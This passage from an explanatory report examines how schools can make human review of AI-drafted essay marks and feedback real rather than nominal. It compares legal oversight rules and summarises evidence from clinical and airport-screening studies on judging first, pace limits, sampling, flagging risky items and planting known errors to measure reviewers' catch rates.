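| Ofqual's rule on AI marking | A person who can judge work against the criteria | The learner's work | They must make a judgement; how much involvement is enough is unsettled | No |
| New York City schools | Nobody, since AI may not determine a grade | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
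| GDPR Article 22, with the 2017 guidelines | Someone competent to change the decision | All the relevant data | Authority to change it; no minimum time | No |
| UK law, with the ICO's draft guidance | A trained and qualified person | The data and factors behind each decision | Authority to change it before it applies; no minimum time | No, but the organisation should record the person's involvement |
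| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A competent, trained person | Enough to understand and interpret the output | Power to override or stop the system; "support", but no minimum time | No |
| California's SB 947 | A person the employer chooses | The software's own data or other supporting information | The employer can't use an output they find wrong; no minimum time | No |
| California's privacy rules | Someone who can interpret the output | The output and any other relevant information | Authority to make or change the decision; no minimum time | No |

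## Which review procedures produce real checking?

No review procedure guarantees real checking, and most of the evidence comes from clinics and airports rather than schools. Regularly planting errors and limiting reviewers' pace have the firmest support. Having people judge an item before they see the AI's output, which researchers often propose, has helped in some experiments and failed in others. Sampling and routing let a school spend the same hours on fewer items, so reviewers have time to check those items properly, but they don't make reviewers more careful.

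### Does it help to judge first?

One procedure is to have the teacher judge the essay before seeing the AI's draft. The teacher reads the essay and enters a mark, or notes the main points a comment should make, and can revise these once the software shows the draft. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, because people have to think before they can accept an answer. It should reduce anchoring, but it uses up much of the time the AI was meant to save.

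In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) describes a test with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's flags along with the image, and eight recorded their own diagnosis before seeing them.

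In the most recent trial, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026), 48 physicians classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The study counted final-year medical students, 37.5% of the group, as physicians. Half of the group saw the AI's recommendation before hearing each recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

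The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. In fact, they had set it to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Those who judged first did no better overall and did worse in the last block, at 52% compared with 65%.

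The table shows how often people gave the right answer when the AI was wrong:

| Task | AI shown first | Person had to think first |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an ingredient | 8% | 27% |
| Reading animal X-rays (clearer findings only) | 62% | 66% |
| Classifying heart sounds (last block) | 65% | 52% |

The meal experiment found the clearest benefit, but participants with no AI did even better, at 49%. The 27% figure combines all three methods, which did not differ significantly, so it doesn't isolate the effect of judging first. The methods mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work.

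The difference on the X-rays is too small to rule out chance. The radiologists who judged first also did slightly worse when the AI was right, at 94% compared with 96%. After they saw the flags, they changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgments, or about 5% of the ones on which they had disagreed with the AI. Judging first can therefore protect people from bad advice by making them ignore advice in general, which is a poor tradeoff if the AI is usually right.

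In the heart-sound trial, the physicians did revise their answers, often for the worse. Among those who judged before seeing the AI's answer, first answers stayed about as accurate throughout. In the last three blocks they were more accurate than the final answers, so some physicians must have switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. Their confidence in their first answers also fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

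The trial gives stronger evidence that judging first can fail than that it does harm. Calculated from the reported spread of scores, the 95% confidence interval for the gap in the last block runs from about two points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. In that block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, which may have confused people. The trial's system also went from 90% to zero within 40 items, which few real systems do.

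Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Anyone looking at a plate can see that the AI has missed the rice, but a heart murmur is harder to be sure of, and the physicians rated their own listening skills at three out of five on average. Grading an essay probably leaves as much room for self-doubt as listening for a murmur.

Evidence from other studies is mixed. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with simulated court cases in which wrong AI advice did more damage when people saw it before judging the defendant. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews influenced shoppers most when the summary came first. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric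 assessments of violence risk. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, the dermatologists all judged first, and wrong advice still cut their accuracy by seven percentage points.

If the AI is very good, seeing its answer first can even work better than answering first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 clinicians written cases and a customised GPT-4. Clinicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they went first and 85% when the AI went first. The difference between the last two scores could be chance, but the AI-first group scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Clinicians who went first took about a minute longer per case (11.5 minutes instead of 10.5), though that could also be chance.

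The trial also found that the AI's supposedly independent diagnoses were anchored on the clinician's. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI did. Marking software should therefore produce the AI's mark without access to the teacher's, and hide it from the teacher until they have finished.

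A first judgment is most useful if the school keeps it. In the heart-sound trial, each physician could overwrite a correct answer without anyone else reviewing the change. A school could instead store both marks and send large disagreements to a second marker, as the GRE did. Most schools could afford this only for some essays.

### Do limits on pace and session length work?

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), cabin-bag screeners at EU airports should normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a stretch, then do something else for at least ten. They can work another position at the checkpoint in between, so the limit takes up less staff time than it seems to.

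*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) says the 20-minute figure probably came from laboratory research on vigilance, in which people often start to miss signals after about 15 minutes. Like the US cap on smear slides, the figure didn't come from tests of the job itself.

Tests on baggage screeners suggest that pace matters more than session length. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, reports a simulation in which one group screened for an hour without a break and another took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening. Both groups kept detecting the same share of threats throughout, although the group without breaks felt more stressed. The screeners knew it was a test, which may have kept them alert.

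Buser and colleagues then ran a four-month trial at a working airport, where 22 screeners could work for up to an hour at a time. Their detection rate held steady at low and average workloads, but when images arrived quickly, they sped up and detected fewer threats as the session went on. The screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the trial may understate the decline among people who have to keep working. The paper also cites an earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez, in which screeners at an airport worked for up to 30 minutes. At more than 5.4 images a minute, the detection rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

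A school would do better to limit the number of essays a teacher reviews per hour, with breaks as a second precaution. A limit on session length alone would do little to stop a teacher from rushing. In 20 minutes, a teacher can approve 60 essays at 20 seconds each, or check just under seven at three minutes each.

However, limiting how fast reviewers work doesn't give them more time. If the school won't pay for the extra hours, it has to decide which essays get a proper check.

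### Is it better to check everything quickly or a few items well?

Suppose an AI has drafted 300 comments, 15 of them wrong, and a teacher has 300 minutes to check them. The catch rates below are assumptions, as is the school's ability to pick out 60 comments that contain 40% of the errors.

| Procedure | Minutes per comment checked | Errors among those comments | Assumed catch rate | Errors caught |
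|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 300 | 1 | 15 | 30% | 4.5 |
| Check 60 at random | 5 | 3 | 80% | 2.4 |
| Check the 60 riskiest | 5 | 6 | 80% | 4.8 |

Checking the riskiest comments catches the most errors, but only by a small margin. The quick check of everything would catch just as many if those 60 comments contained 37.5% of the errors instead of 40%, or if the teacher caught 32% of errors at a minute per comment. A school would have to measure these rates to choose sensibly between the two. All three procedures leave more than ten of the 15 errors in place, so if the errors are serious, the school needs more hours or a better AI.

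The random sample catches the fewest errors, but it is the only one of the three that gives a fair estimate of the AI's error rate. If the teacher finds three wrong comments among the 60 in one stack, the 95% confidence interval for the share of comments the teacher would call wrong runs from about 2% to 14%. If the teacher finds 30 among 600 across ten stacks, the interval narrows to between 3.5% and 7%. The true error rate is somewhat higher, because the teacher misses some errors even at five minutes each.

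A sample can also reveal a sudden malfunction, like the one most physicians in the heart-sound trial didn't notice. The school could hold back the whole stack if the teacher finds six or more wrong comments among the 60. With the assumed 80% catch rate, that would happen to about 3% of stacks at the usual error rate of 5%, but to about 93% if the error rate jumped to 20%.

When reviewers check only a sample of comments, wrong comments outside the sample reach students uncorrected. This may be acceptable for practice essays if students know that nobody has checked most of the comments. For final marks in the UK, the ICO's draft guidance rules out sampling as a substitute for review.

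### How should a school choose the risky items?

A school can send an item to a person because the AI is likely to be wrong, or because an error would do a lot of damage. Texas does both with its state tests. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) recommends that grading software flag uncertain, inconsistent or incomplete cases.

Flagging items for review is useful only if most items are left unflagged. One flag marked 46 of AlGhamdi's 60 exam reports. Predicting which items teachers will edit is also a poor way to choose what to flag, because it misses the problems teachers tend to overlook.

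Disagreement between two AI models is also an unreliable way to flag errors, because models often make the same mistakes. People can share an AI's mistakes as well. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, notes that sending disagreements to an arbitrator can fix an AI's error only if the human readers didn't make it too.

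In the example above, nine of the 15 errors are in the 240 comments that nobody reads. To estimate how many errors its flags miss, a school should use some of its checks on randomly chosen unflagged comments. If the teacher used 15 of the 60 checks in each stack this way, the school would have checked 300 unflagged comments after 20 stacks. At the example's error rate of 3.75%, about 11 of them would be wrong.

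### Should reviewers give reasons for approving?

A school could make approving feedback as much work as rejecting it by asking for a reason in both cases, which the Home Office's immigration tool did not do. For example, before approving the comment "good use of evidence", a teacher would have to select the sentence in the essay that contains the evidence.

There is little direct evidence that having reviewers record their reasons helps them catch more errors. The closest example is *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, in which trainee radiologists read mammograms, saw an AI's output and recorded their reasons for any changes. When they changed the category, their reasons were split fairly evenly between the AI pointing out something they had overlooked and trusting it more than their own judgment. When they changed only how confident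 they were, the main reason was trust in the AI. Recorded reasons can therefore help distinguish a second look from deference, if people report them honestly. But the study didn't test whether recording them led to better decisions.

Giving reasons also takes time. At 30 seconds each, 300 reasons would take up half of the 300 minutes. It can become a formality, as when Cigna's doctors pasted in wording a nurse had already written. A sentence selected from the essay is harder to fake than "I agree with this comment", and a supervisor can check it in seconds.

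A quicker version would require a reason for one approval in ten, chosen at random after the teacher clicks "approve". That would take about 15 minutes for 300 comments. The software could also make checking easier by linking each claim in a comment to the relevant passage. *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

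### What can schools learn from false threats at airports?

Many airports continually test their screeners by having X-ray machines add fake images of guns, knives or bombs to pictures of real bags, a method called threat image projection. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether it was fake. EU rules require extra training for screeners who detect too few of the fake images.

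This measures how well people check, and it also makes threats more common. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* reports that people in a video surveillance simulation missed about 45% of threats when there were two in two hours, but 25% when threats were more frequent. The test of new US airport screeners suggested the same, but neither result shows how long the improvement lasts.

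The best evidence on the measurements comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, in which Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who detected more of the fake threats were also more likely to pass these tests.

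However, the screeners detected fake threats at a higher rate than real items, perhaps because some fakes looked artificial. Their detection rate for fakes also rose over the four years. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the pictures. A school that reused ten planted errors would have the same problem.

It took about 100 fake threats per person to tell stronger screeners from weaker ones with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. This is enough for a first impression, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 for decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 fake threats per person.

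At this airport, 2.9% of bags contained a fake threat. At the same rate, a stack of 300 comments would contain about nine planted errors, so a teacher would need to review 11 or 12 stacks to see 100 of them. A school could plant errors more often, but the test would then be less realistic.

### How can a school measure a reviewer's catch rate?

A school should start by collecting real AI errors, ideally from essays that teachers have marked independently. It can then plant similar errors, including omissions and slightly wrong marks, in roughly the same proportions. The errors should appear at random points in the stack. The school should count an error as caught only if the teacher corrects or rejects the faulty part, not if the teacher just makes a wrong comment friendlier.

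Suppose a teacher catches eight of 20 planted errors. The catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 61% (by the Wilson method, which suits small samples). If the AI gets 15 of 300 comments wrong and the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, a 40% catch rate leaves nine wrong comments after sign-off. Across the confidence interval, that number ranges from about six to 12.

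Twenty errors are enough to show that this teacher's approval doesn't make a comment safe, but too few to rank colleagues. If ten teachers together catch 80 of 200 errors, the interval for the department's catch rate narrows to 33–47%. The interval should be somewhat wider if some teachers are much better than others.

The school also needs to know how often the teacher changes sound comments. It could add 40 comments that two other teachers have independently judged to be sound. If the teacher changes eight of the 20 wrong comments (40%) and two of the 40 sound ones (5%), the teacher can tell them apart to some extent. If the teacher instead changes 16 of the sound ones, also 40%, the result is no better than chance.

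Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, proposes planting known errors, measuring how many of them reviewers catch, and setting thresholds at which the machine must defer to a person. Someone should decide in advance what happens if reviewers catch too few. A department might decide, for example, that if teachers catch fewer than 60% of planted errors, they will mark independently until the department has given them more time or changed the software.

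### Is it ethical to plant errors in students' feedback?

Planting errors in real feedback to test teachers puts students at risk. If a teacher misses a planted error and the software sends it, a student could rewrite a good paragraph or lose marks. The school therefore has to make sure that no planted error can reach a student, even if the reviewer approves it.

The safest way to plant errors is to avoid using current students' work. Some airports insert pictures of entire fictional bags among the real ones, and a school could add invented essays, or old ones with the writers' permission and their names removed. Staff could then check beforehand that each planted error is realistic and that the rest of the comment is sound. A teacher might notice that an essay's writer isn't in the class, so the software should hide the names on all essays during review.

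If the school does use current work, it can copy another practice from the airports. After a screener detects a fake threat, the screener has to inspect the bag again without it, because the bag may also contain a real one. For an AI comment, the procedure could be:

1. The software keeps the AI's original comment and blocks the planted version from being sent.
2. As soon as the teacher approves or corrects the planted version, the software reveals the error.
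3. The teacher reviews the original comment, which nobody has checked yet.
4. Before the school returns the essays, the software confirms that it has withdrawn every planted error. If one is missing, it holds back the whole stack.

Even with these safeguards, a school shouldn't plant errors in final exam marks or in feedback that a student needs urgently. It can use old scripts to test whether reviewers catch errors, without the same risk.

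Teachers deserve fair treatment too. The screeners in the four-year study knew that the airport was monitoring them with fake threats, but not which bags would contain one. A school can tell teachers that it plants errors without saying where. It should also count the time the tests take as part of teachers' workload, and shouldn't discipline anyone over a handful of misses. A teacher who catches eight of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from 22% to 61%, so that score is a reason to offer help or run a longer test.

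Immediate feedback can give reviewers false reassurance. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever encounter fake threats may assume a bag is safe once the machine shows it contained no fake. A teacher might relax in the same way after finding the planted error in a stack. Airports also run covert tests with real objects, partly for this reason. A school could similarly have a second teacher independently mark a few essays after sign-off, without telling the first teacher which ones.
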